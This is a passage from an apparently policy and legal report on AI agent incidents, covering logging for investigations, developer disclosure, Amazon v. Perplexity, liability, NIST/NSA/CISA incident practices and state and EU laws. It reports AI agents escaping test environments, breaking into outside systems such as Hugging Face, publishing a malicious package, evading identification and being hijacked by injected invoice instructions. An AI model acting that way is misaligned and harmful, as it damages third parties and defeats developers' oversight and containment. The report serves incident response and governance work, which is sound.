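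The next step is to find out who put the false number in the invoice. If the invoice also contained a hidden instruction to ignore the register, the attack was an indirect prompt injection. If it contained only the false number, it was ordinary invoice fraud, which might also have fooled a human clerk. The log therefore has to include the invoice exactly as the agent read it, since a hidden instruction may not be visible on a printed copy.

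The company contributed to the mistaken payment along with the forger, because it let one agent use an emailed document instead of the company's own register and let another pay without comparing the two. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory, a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for finding causes in the whole system instead of one faulty part. An investigator using it would ask why nobody had required the comparison, as well as which agent chose the wrong number.

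If the records don't share a job number, the investigator has to match them by time and content. If the execution agent makes a payment every ten seconds and the agents' clocks differ by up to 30 seconds either way, about six payments could match each request. The investigator can usually tell them apart by amount, but not if the company is paying many suppliers the same monthly fee.

If the retrieval agent's log is missing, the other two logs still show who asked for the payment, under what authority, and that 902 came from the retrieval agent, but not where the agent got it. The invoice may have contained the false number, which would point to an outside fraudster. Someone may have changed the register and changed it back after the payment, which would point to an employee or stolen credentials. Or the agent may have confused two suppliers, with no fraud involved.

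The bank may be able to rule out a mix-up by identifying the account's owner, but that would not show whether the invoice was forged or the register was tampered with. Finding 902 in the invoice today does not prove that the agent read this version, or read the invoice at all. The register's change history might settle the question if it is still intact. The agencies want operators to hold any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

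### What developers disclose

Operators and their investigators use logs, but other people also need information about agents. A customer needs to know that an agent is handling their business, what it did and how to challenge a mistake. A shop that an agent visits needs to know that the visitor is a program and whom to contact if it misbehaves. The public needs test results and accounts of past failures to judge which agents to trust, whether or not the law requires a report to the authorities.

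In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used general-purpose agents as they stood at the end of 2025. They looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent, 1,350 in all, and found nothing for 227 (17%). They found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety (56%).

Only four of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index had published safety evaluations of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four are among the 13 agents that the Index's website lists as having frontier levels of autonomy, so the other nine had none. Developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and there was no information about outside testing for 23 agents.

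Most agents do not disclose by default to users or third parties that they are AI, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026), a trade publication for online retailers. It also reports a weaker finding, that most do not clearly document whether they identify themselves to websites. The researchers used public information and did not test the agents, so they could have missed some that identify themselves but don't document it. For many business agents, the publication adds, it is unclear whether anyone can monitor individual runs. A buyer of such an agent can't tell in advance whether it would produce the records needed to trace a wrong payment.

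A developer with a blank entry in the Index may still have run tests. Staufer and colleagues also excluded information about the underlying models, so if a company had tested its model thoroughly but published nothing about the agent, its tests did not count. This is strict but reasonable, because the tools attached to a model largely determine what damage it can do. Nearly all the agents rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families, and the company selling an agent often did not build its model.

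The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* describes basic safety disclosure as "dangerously lagging". The Index supports the claim that disclosure is lagging, but a count of public documents can't show how dangerous the gap is. The Index also predates OpenAI's and Anthropic's detailed accounts, published in 2026, of break-ins by their agents.

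### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that its agent shopped on Amazon's site without identifying itself. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can find and buy goods for its user. Amazon requires AI agents in its shop to act transparently, and its complaint alleges that Perplexity ignored this requirement, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Amazon set up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and it says Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got around it.

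In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of deliberately evading identification, which Amazon said hindered its efforts to manage security risks. Perplexity called the legal threat bullying and an attack on user choice (Insurance Journal, 2025). Amazon sued in November.

On 9 March 2026 a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the district court reasoned that Amazon had not authorised the access, regardless of what its customers had allowed. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit appeals court put the order on hold before it took effect. The appeals court overturned the order on 4 August.

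The appeal depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the browser on the user's own computer fetches Amazon's page. The assistant then takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool, and that Amazon was therefore unlikely to win its hacking claim against Perplexity. A similar claim under California law failed for the same reason.

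The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary users criminals, because the same definition of access applies in criminal cases. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the ruling but stresses that it is narrow. The judges expressly did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other ways, such as under tort law, which covers negligence and other civil wrongs. They also left Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service and did not decide whether an agent must identify itself.

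The ruling depends heavily on how Comet works. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) advises developers to avoid direct connections between their own servers and the websites their agents use. A court might rule differently on an agent that runs in its developer's data centre and logs in to Amazon from there, even if the shopper notices no difference.

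Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against agents' "rogue actions" (MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The August ruling settled only the injunction, so the case went back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). Amazon now relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted.

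Amazon has begun to block Meta's AI assistant, Muse. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials, whereas Meta says Muse cannot see passwords. Amazon's objections are partly commercial, since it also complains that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages. But its objection to agents that don't identify themselves is reasonable, because they make responsibility harder to trace. If an undeclared agent orders ten lamps instead of one, the shop's records may show only an order from the customer's account, so the shop can't tell whether the customer or the agent made the mistake.

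### The case against full disclosure

Operators have good reasons not to publish everything. A thief who knows that a person checks every payment above €10,000 will ask for €9,900 to avoid the check. Logs can also expose private data. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents attract attackers because they gather users' requests, company documents and the keys to outside tools in one place. A complete log copies much of this material, which gives attackers a second target.

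The main reply is that different people need different information. An investigator may need the whole log, while a customer needs only the record of their own transactions. The public can learn how often testers hijacked an agent without learning the wording of the attacks. The published safety evaluations of four agents suggest that most developers could disclose much more than they do. There is a stronger case for withholding the exact threshold for a payment check, because it would mainly help thieves.

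Operators can reduce the privacy risk by keeping passwords and keys out of logs, since an investigator needs to know which key an agent used but not the key itself. They can also log a hash of a sensitive document and store the document under stricter access. Hashing protects short numbers poorly because they have so few possible values. An eight-digit account number has only 100 million, and someone who steals the log can hash them all on an ordinary computer in minutes and look for a match. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this as long as the thief does not have the key. If someone deletes the stored document, investigators cannot recover it from the hash.

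Deleting old logs protects privacy, but an operator may need them for longer than it expects. Anthropic found one of its 2026 incidents at least seven months after it began. A company that deletes logs after 90 days would no longer have had the logs from the start of that incident.

Agents have less reason to hide from the shops they visit. An agent can identify itself and its operator without naming the customer, and this gives an attacker little help. The stronger objection, and the better part of Perplexity's case, is that a shop can use the information to shut out a competitor's agent or show it worse offers, which harms users. But this supports limiting when shops may refuse agents more than it supports letting agents pass as people.

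### Who may have to pay

An AI agent is not a legal person and cannot be sued, so a claim has to be against its developer, its operator (lawyers often say "deployer") or the user who gave it the task. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise operators to define legal accountability for their agents in advance. This helps inside a company, but an internal policy does not bind an outsider who has been harmed.

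The details vary by country, but the main possibilities are these:

| | Contract | Negligence | EU product liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Broken promises to its customers, often up to a cap | Careless design or testing | Defects, even without carelessness |
| Operator | Orders its agent places | Careless set-up or supervision | Mainly if it imports or substantially modifies the product |
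| User | Breach of a website's terms | Careless instructions | Normally none |

An agent's order can bind its operator. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows software to form a contract even if no person reviewed what it did. In the payment example, the company still owes the paper supplier €8,400, because it paid someone else. It could try to recover the money from the agent's developer, but software contracts often cap such claims. If the cap is one year's fees of €3,000, the company can recover no more than that.

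Users have contracts too, and Amazon's notice to people using Muse referred to conditions that its customers had accepted. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now pursue Perplexity's users, since the court held that the users are the ones who access the site.

In a negligence claim, the claimant generally has to show that the defendant owed them reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused their loss. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The chatbot only gave advice, but the reasoning seems to apply at least as well to an agent that makes payments. Many legal systems restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses,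 so a person injured by a drone usually has a better chance of succeeding than a company that paid a false invoice. The European Commission proposed a directive to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

Product liability does not require proof of carelessness. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. The damage can be death, injury, harm to property not used exclusively for work, or the loss of data not used for professional purposes.

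Only individuals can claim under the directive, and not for purely financial loss, so the company in the payment example could not use it. A pedestrian hit by a delivery drone might be able to claim, as might a family whose photos an agent deleted. If an attacker hijacked the drone through a security defect, the manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes the pedestrian because an attacker was involved. An operator that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can become liable as a manufacturer. Retraining an agent's model might count as a substantial modification, but courts have not yet settled which changes qualify.

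The directive also makes logs more important. Once a claimant presents a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. If the defendant does not comply, the court presumes the product was defective. The order covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so a manufacturer that never kept logs might avoid this presumption. However, the court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer may rebut that presumption, but without logs it will have little evidence.

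## What voluntary guidance asks and what gives it force

A court deciding whether an operator was careless needs some idea of what careful operators do. For AI agents, most written advice on this is voluntary. The *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 are a useful example, because the agencies wrote them for the kind of developer whose agents had broken into outside systems that summer. The ten practices fall into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

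### The ten practices at work

*Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. It singles out unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards.

Practice 1 is to build technical controls. A developer would set up computers for a single test and wipe them afterwards, block any channel between agents that the task doesn't need, and state in the instructions which systems are off limits. The summer's tests at OpenAI and Anthropic lacked some of these precautions. The agencies also want developers to find places where an agent could leave something that survives the test and, above all, to find any way to copy a model's weights or run a model unmonitored. They advise developers to assume agents will frequently find and exploit configuration mistakes.

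An auditor with access to the test system can check much of this by running a harmless program in place of the agent. The program tries to contact an address that is not on the permitted list and to leave a file for the next test. If either attempt works, that control has failed. An outsider without access to the test system must rely on the developer's statements or the auditor's report.

Most items in this practice refer to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general catalogue of security outcomes, so auditors can reuse checks they already know. The advice to give agents clear instructions has no such reference, presumably because ordinary software doesn't interpret its instructions.

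Practice 2 is to prepare the organisation and its staff. The developer decides in advance what counts as an incident or near-miss and how to score its severity, runs drills, opens a channel for reports from outsiders, and works with independent auditors. The channel matters because developers do not always find their own incidents. Simonnet writes in *The Rise of Rogue AI Agents* that Meta learned of its summer incident from a testing partner.

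Saul (2026), who runs the Amazon Web Services team that helps customers with security incidents, recommends that organisations do four things between incidents. They should list their non-human identities, such as service accounts and keys, map where their data flows, write down how their systems fail, and draw a decision tree for containment. An outsider can test an organisation's reporting channel by writing to it and timing the reply. Drills are harder to judge, since a company can hold an easy one. A list of the faults a drill exposed, with the date each was fixed, is better evidence than a certificate of attendance.

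Practices 3 and 4 concern monitoring, without which a developer may not know that it has anything to respond to.

Practice 5 is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, a forum post, recommends spending the first six hours preserving evidence, before anyone settles on an explanation. Staff would secure the logs, record which versions of the model and the test were in use, save the full sequence of prompts and outputs, and restrict access to all of it. They would also keep the record of what the agent did separate from theories about why it did it.

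Whether an organisation keeps its logs long enough is easier to check. In 2020 CISA and its foreign counterparts advised organisations to keep critical logs for at least a year, according to Route Fifty's *CISA, International Counterparts Highlight Mistakes Organizations Make After a Cyber Intrusion* (2020). This advice was general and not written for AI agents. An auditor could ask for the complete records of 20 runs chosen at random from the past year. If one run in ten has gaps in its records, the auditor has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of finding at least one such run.

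Practice 6 is to mitigate and shut down undesired activity. Johnson reports that the agencies want companies to have policies on when to take a model or a test offline. Saul's decision tree is meant for the same moment, and sets out what staff can isolate without breaking other services and the consequences of doing nothing. Stopping the model may not be enough. For example, stopping Anthropic's Mythos 5 would not have removed the malicious package it had published. A realistic drill therefore measures how long it takes for every sub-agent, program and credential to stop working, which an auditor can time.

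Practice 7 is to verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume. In the summer, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face within a week after the company resumed testing, which shows why this is a separate practice. A developer following it would first retry the original escape and confirm that it no longer works. According to Johnson, the agencies also want executives, once they know the risks, to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. The evidence to ask for is a dated decision with a name on it and the results of the repeated escape attempt.

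The last three practices concern people outside the company. Practice 8 is to coordinate with affected parties. The developer has to work out from its logs whose systems the agent reached, then give those organisations the times, network addresses and stolen credentials they need to search their own records. The organisations know when they were told and what they received, so they can best judge whether the developer followed this practice.

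Practice 9 is to notify the government. In *Voluntary Cyber Incident Reporting*, CISA asks every organisation that experiences a cyber incident to report it. PubKGroup, a publisher for government contractors, lists ten items that CISA wants in a report, including the time and place, a detailed narrative, the number of people or systems affected, and who else knows. None is specific to AI, so a developer would have to describe the model and its permissions in the narrative. *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a November revision that removes duplicate questions and helps analysts decide which reports to handle first. Linking reports would have helped with the summer incidents that came from a single faulty exercise.

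Practice 10 is to share information publicly. Anyone can read a published account and judge its detail, but if a developer has published nothing, readers can't tell from that whether it had no incidents, missed them or kept quiet about them.

### Victims, reporting and self-assessment

Parnes (2026) objects in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the agencies leave victims exposed. The criticism is fair about the guidance's intended readers. Practice 8 and the reporting channel in practice 2 could help an organisation that an agent has broken into, but only if the developer provides them. The practices give the victim no way to make the developer cooperate.

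The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, offers some help for victims. Its readiness check covers the case where a supplier's internal test breaches a company's own systems. The company should know whom to call, what to request and what it owes its customers. The institute also recommends canary tokens, which are decoy files or credentials that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use raises an alarm. An agent that issues thousands of commands is more likely to touch one than a careful human intruder. If each command has a 0.1% chance of setting off a canary, independently of the others, an intruder who issues 50 commands has about a 5% chance of doing so, and an agent that issues 3,000 has about a 95% chance. A defending team that had faced an AI-run attack told the institute that the team should have had such decoys in place.

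Under CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines*, federal civilian agencies must notify CISA of security incidents, but reporting is voluntary for everyone else. Some US states do impose reporting duties on the largest AI developers. A wider federal duty has been pending since Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022, but in late September Poireault (2026), in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*, still described key details as uncertain. That law mainly covers incidents that infrastructure organisations suffer, so if a developer's agent broke into a power company, the power company would have to report it but the developer might not.

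The practices also leave a lot to the developer's judgement. Suppose an agent scans an outside network during a test but doesn't enter it. One developer may record a control incident, another a near-miss, and a third nothing, because it doesn't consider the scan significant. Without a common severity scale, nobody can compare the developers' incident counts, and the most scrupulous developer may look the most dangerous because it records more incidents.

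Independent auditors are the main check on this. Johnson reports that critics say Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few little-known evaluators, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why they don't use established incident response firms. The concern about capacity is reasonable. But experience with office network break-ins doesn't automatically qualify a firm to read an agent's reasoning, and METR did find faults in OpenAI's monitoring. A team with both kinds of expertise would probably work best.

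In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that the AI companies moved quickly to lock down their test environments after the summer, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace. A developer can follow practices 5 to 10 conscientiously and still report no incidents because it has detected none, a problem auditors can't solve by reading incident reports.

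### From a request for information to a final text

Agencies often begin by consulting the public, as NIST did in January 2026 with its request for information on agent security. Companies, researchers and campaign groups replied through a public docket, including the Future of Life Institute, which works on large-scale risks from AI (Mallah (2026), in *NIST RFI Response*). NIST then summarised the replies. *Agents of Chaos* reports that NIST also announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February, with agents' identity, authorisation and security as its priorities.

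CISA (2024) released the National Cyber Incident Response Plan as a draft for comment in December 2024 and numbered every line, which lets commenters object to an exact phrase. It also warned that the plan was not a step-by-step manual, since every incident is different. The agency revises the draft, sometimes publishes a second one, and eventually issues a final text. Readers can easily mistake a draft for settled advice, because both look official and circulate for years.

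Workshops run alongside the drafts. On 14 May more than 400 people from government, industry and universities attended a NIST workshop on managing AI incidents. NIST published the findings on 2 November. Its list of future work includes updating its general guide to incident response, improving evidence collection, and clarifying which duties belong to developers, operators and users.

Voluntary guidance is published at very different speeds, and urgency seems to affect the pace more than a text's voluntary status does. The October practices came out 88 days after OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. NIST took far longer over the guide they build on, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), which replaced a version from 2012. The guidelines on misuse of AI models have remained in draft since January 2025.

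### The main texts compared

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, from January 2023, is the broadest of the American texts. It groups work on AI risk under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage) and lets each organisation set its own thresholds. NIST's planned control overlays are much more specific. An overlay selects and adapts controls from SP 800-53, the agency's existing catalogue of security controls, to suit a particular technology. The August 2025 proposal included one overlay for single agents and another for groups of agents.

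The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes a list of the ten most serious risks in agentic applications. The list starts with the hijacking of an agent's goal and ends with rogue agents. Developers can turn each entry into tests, but OWASP does not certify products against the list.

The European standards body ETSI has gone further towards formal requirements with EN 304 223, which is based on a British government code of practice. Its 13 principles cover an AI system's life from design to disposal. The standard separates mandatory provisions ("shall") from recommended ones ("should"), so an assessor can go through the mandatory ones one by one.

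ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly publish ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. Accredited bodies can certify an organisation against it. The certificate shows that the organisation has a working process for dealing with AI risks, but it does not prove that a particular agent resists prompt injection. ISO and the IEC have also been developing ISO/IEC 27090, a standard on security threats to AI systems.

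Two more texts deal with incidents. *AI Incident Response* (2026), by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, contains response playbooks and a scheme for assigning roles. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, has written an overview for managers, response teams and policymakers, which it says is not a list of best practices.

| Text | Author | Main audience | What an outsider can test | Status |
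|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | ASD's ACSC and partners | Organisations that build or run agents | Individual controls, but no pass mark | Published May 2026 |
| *Key Practices* | NIST, NSA and CISA | Developers training or testing capable agents | Some controls and drills, but no pass mark | Version 1.0, October 2026 |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | Any organisation using AI | Little, because each organisation sets its own thresholds | Published January 2023 |
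| Control overlays for AI | NIST | Users of SP 800-53, especially federal agencies | Specific controls | Proposed August 2025 |
| Incident response guide | NIST | Any organisation with computers to protect | Plans, roles and records | Published April 2025; update planned |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | OWASP | Developers and security testers | Whether an agent withstands each kind of attack | Published December 2025 |
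| EN 304 223 | ETSI | Developers and operators of AI systems | Each mandatory provision | European standard, December 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC | Any organisation developing or using AI | The management process, through certification | Published December 2023 |
| *AI Incident Response* | Coalition for Secure AI | Incident response teams | Playbooks, through drills | Version 1.0 |
| Overview of AI incident response | Japan AISI | Managers, response teams, policymakers | Little | Version 1.0 |

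A company with a purchasing agent could use several of these together. The May guide would help it decide what to let the agent do, OWASP's list could guide its testing, and the Coalition's playbooks would help if something went wrong. The October practices would be a poor starting point, since they are written for developers with test environments and model weights to protect. The NSA nevertheless "strongly" encourages all organisations that use AI to adopt them, and considers them especially important for people who protect military systems and defence contractors.

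### How voluntary texts gain force

Governments can make guidance a condition of sale. NIST's SP 800-171, a set of 110 security requirements for contractors' computers, is not binding by itself, but the US Department of Defense writes it into contracts. In 2021 the contractor MORSECORP gave itself a score of 104 on a scale from −203 to 110. The next year a consultant put the true score at −142. The company did not correct its score until three months after it received a subpoena, and in March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the government's claims. The government's case rested on the contracts and the inaccurate score, so the requirements' voluntary origin did not protect the company. The October practices could also be written into defence contracts, although they would need more precise wording before anyone could score compliance.

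Private contracts can make voluntary guidance binding without government involvement. Card networks require shops to follow an industry security standard, PCI DSS, through a series of contracts with banks and payment processors. After criminals stole card numbers from the restaurant company P.F. Chang's, Mastercard charged the company's processor about $1.9 million, and the processor passed the bill on to P.F. Chang's under their contract. In 2016 a federal court held that the company's cyber insurance did not cover it. A company buying an AI agent could similarly require its supplier to keep logs for a year and report control incidents within a day. A small customer may lack the bargaining power to get such terms from a large AI company.

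Insurers can ask about security before they sell a policy and contest the policy later if the answers were false. In 2022 Travelers asked a court to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, a manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. Travelers said the company had wrongly stated that it used multi-factor authentication, a login check that requires more than a password, across its systems. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. An insurer could also ask whether each AI agent has its own identity. But insurers can instead exclude agents from cover, which leaves them little reason to check how customers run them. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies.

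Lawmakers can refer to a voluntary text instead of writing their own. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, gives a defence to a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review, if it substantially complies with NIST's risk framework for generative AI or a similar recognised framework. Compliance remains optional, but a company that ignores the framework gives up a possible defence. An executive order can turn guidance into standard procedure within government. CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024), which came from such an order, set procedures for federal civilian agencies. For other organisations, CISA says only that future versions may be useful.

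Lawmakers can also adopt a practice that companies started. Before any law required it, several AI developers began publishing frontier safety policies, which state how they will test for catastrophic risks and what they will do if they find them. In *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Zhang and Kodama (2025) found that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and recent US state laws were converging on such policies. They recommend that China require these policies too.

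A company's opponent in court can use guidance to show that the company should have known better. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued the hotel group Wyndham after hackers broke into its systems three times. Wyndham argued that it had no fair notice of what the law required. In 2015 an appeals court rejected this argument, partly because the FTC had published a guide in 2007 that advised against many of the practices at issue. Wyndham settled before trial. The case concerned unfair business practices, but a claimant in a negligence case could use guidance in much the same way.

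A defendant can't escape liability simply by showing that everyone else ignored the advice too. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs had them at the time, but the judges reasoned that a whole industry may lag behind what reasonable care requires.

It is uncertain how much weight a court would give the October practices. An office company sued over its purchasing agent could point out that the agencies wrote mainly for AI developers, and the claimant could cite NSA's advice to all users in reply. The question had not come up by August, when Simonnet found no lawsuit or enforcement action over the summer's incidents. There is also a risk that companies will keep fewer near-miss records if they expect those records to be used as evidence against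 them.

### Evidence on adoption

Nobody has published a good measurement of how many organisations follow the guidance on AI agents. Hengesbaugh, who advises companies on such matters at the law firm Baker McKenzie, writes in *Thought for the week* (2026) that many organisations have tested plans for ordinary cyber incidents but not many have updated them for AI. Hengesbaugh gives no figures. In-Q-Tel's *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026), a presentation by an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, also describes few organisations as prepared. In-Q-Tel runs exercises in which staff rehearse an AI failure, such as discovering bias in a tool for detecting fake videos just as a government depends on its verdict. Both sources have seen many organisations from the inside, but both also offer help with the problem they describe.

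The AI Agent Index found few published safety evaluations. This is firmer evidence, but only about what companies disclose, because a company could follow most of the May guide without publishing anything.

Good voluntary advice can fail to reach most businesses. The UK government launched Cyber Essentials, a certificate for five basic security measures, in 2014, but only 12% of businesses in its *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2024* had heard of it, although awareness was much higher among large firms. Guidance on AI agents may do better among the leading developers, who are a smaller and better-informed audience, than among the thousands of companies that install agents, which are more like the businesses in the survey.

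MORSECORP's own score and the consultant's were 246 points apart, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask companies whether they comply. One case that ended in a legal settlement is not typical, but it shows how inaccurate an unchecked self-assessment can be.

### Speed against uneven uptake

The agencies responded to the summer's break-ins within three months, which is faster than legislators usually act. They can also revise the practices as developers learn more, and they say they expect new technical solutions to change the details. A law that specified the details of a sandbox in 2026 might require developers to keep controls that agents had already learned to defeat.

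Low uptake can cancel out this advantage. Suppose guidance takes effect after three months and 30% of operators follow it, while a binding rule takes three years and 90% comply. Over five years, the guidance protects the average operator for about 17 months (0.3 × 57) and the rule for about 22 (0.9 × 24). If the guidance comes first and the rule replaces it, the total is between 31 and 32 months. The percentages are invented, but the example shows why the choice between guidance and law is partly a false one.

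Averages also make voluntary guidance look more effective than it is, because the organisations that follow it are often those that were already careful. If the 30% who follow it would have caused only 10% of the incidents, even perfect advice can prevent no more than that 10%. The victims of the other 90% don't benefit from the guidance, and they had no say in whether the operator followed it. This is the best argument for making at least some of the practices compulsory.

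Some of the practices would suit a law better than others. A duty to tell victims and the government about a break-in would need little revision as agents change. Such disclosure mainly benefits people other than the developer, so developers have the least incentive to do it voluntarily. Advice on how to isolate a test environment goes out of date quickly, and developers have their own reasons to follow it. A legislature could therefore reasonably start with practices 8 and 9 and leave most of practice 1 to guidance.

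## Binding rules for AI developers and users

If an AI agent breaks into someone's system, voluntary guidance does not oblige the developer to tell the victim. Three American states and the European Union now have binding rules on AI, and older laws on hacking and network security also apply. The AI rules mostly cover large developers. A company that only uses an AI purchasing agent falls outside all three state laws and has few duties under the EU's AI Act.

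| Rule | Who is bound | Main duties | Applies from | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operated in New York | Much the same, but report within 72 hours; register with the state | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million |
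| Illinois, SB 315 | Much the same | Much the same, with 72 hours to report; yearly independent audit | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Their developers | Test the model, reduce risks, secure it, report serious incidents | August 2025; fines since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
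| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Their developers and business users | Resist attacks, keep logs, ensure human oversight, report serious incidents | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | The same for most breaches |
| EU NIS2 Directive | Medium and large organisations in listed sectors | Manage cyber risks; warn the authorities within 24 hours | October 2024, through national laws | At least €10 million or 2% of turnover for the most important organisations |
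| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Everyone | Not to enter computers intentionally without authorisation | 1986 | Prison, fines and damages |

### The three state laws

California's law came first, and the other two states copied much of its wording. Its text is reproduced in *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The law defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Anyone who has trained one, or started to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

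A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, protects its model weights, responds to incidents and deals with models that get around oversight during internal use. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of internal use, normally every three months.

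All frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Only large developers face a penalty for failing to report.

New York's deadline is much tighter. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets it at 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident occurred or knows enough to reasonably believe so. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement naming their owners and contacts, with a penalty of $1,000 for each day it is missing. IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, reports that the act's original version allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later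 ones. The final limits are $1 million and $3 million. For a company that only just counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

None of the three laws specifies whose knowledge starts the deadline. A regulator could argue that OpenAI had known of the problem since late May, when one internal team noticed the agents' messages. The company could reply that nobody understood the messages at that point.

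Unlike the other two states, Illinois requires an independent audit. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes it as a yearly third-party compliance audit for developers with revenue above $500 million. Skadden, another law firm, gives 1 January 2028 as the start date in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The May version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), barred auditors from having a financial interest in the developer and barred developers from tying payment to the result. It also required developers to publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days. These details may have changed before the governor signed the act in July, but Illinois Senate Democrats confirm that the signed act has the 72-hour deadline.

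SB 53 also protects employees who assess or manage critical safety risks if they report dangers to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Outside evaluators are not on that list. This could matter in a dispute that Duball describes in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators, and said they had mishandled sensitive information. Other whistleblower laws might still apply to such a case.

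### The European Union's AI Act and NIS2

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for high-risk systems. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". This threshold is a tenth of the American one. The developer must test the model, including by simulated attack, and reduce any risks found. The developer must also secure the model and the computers that hold it, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the Commission's AI Office.

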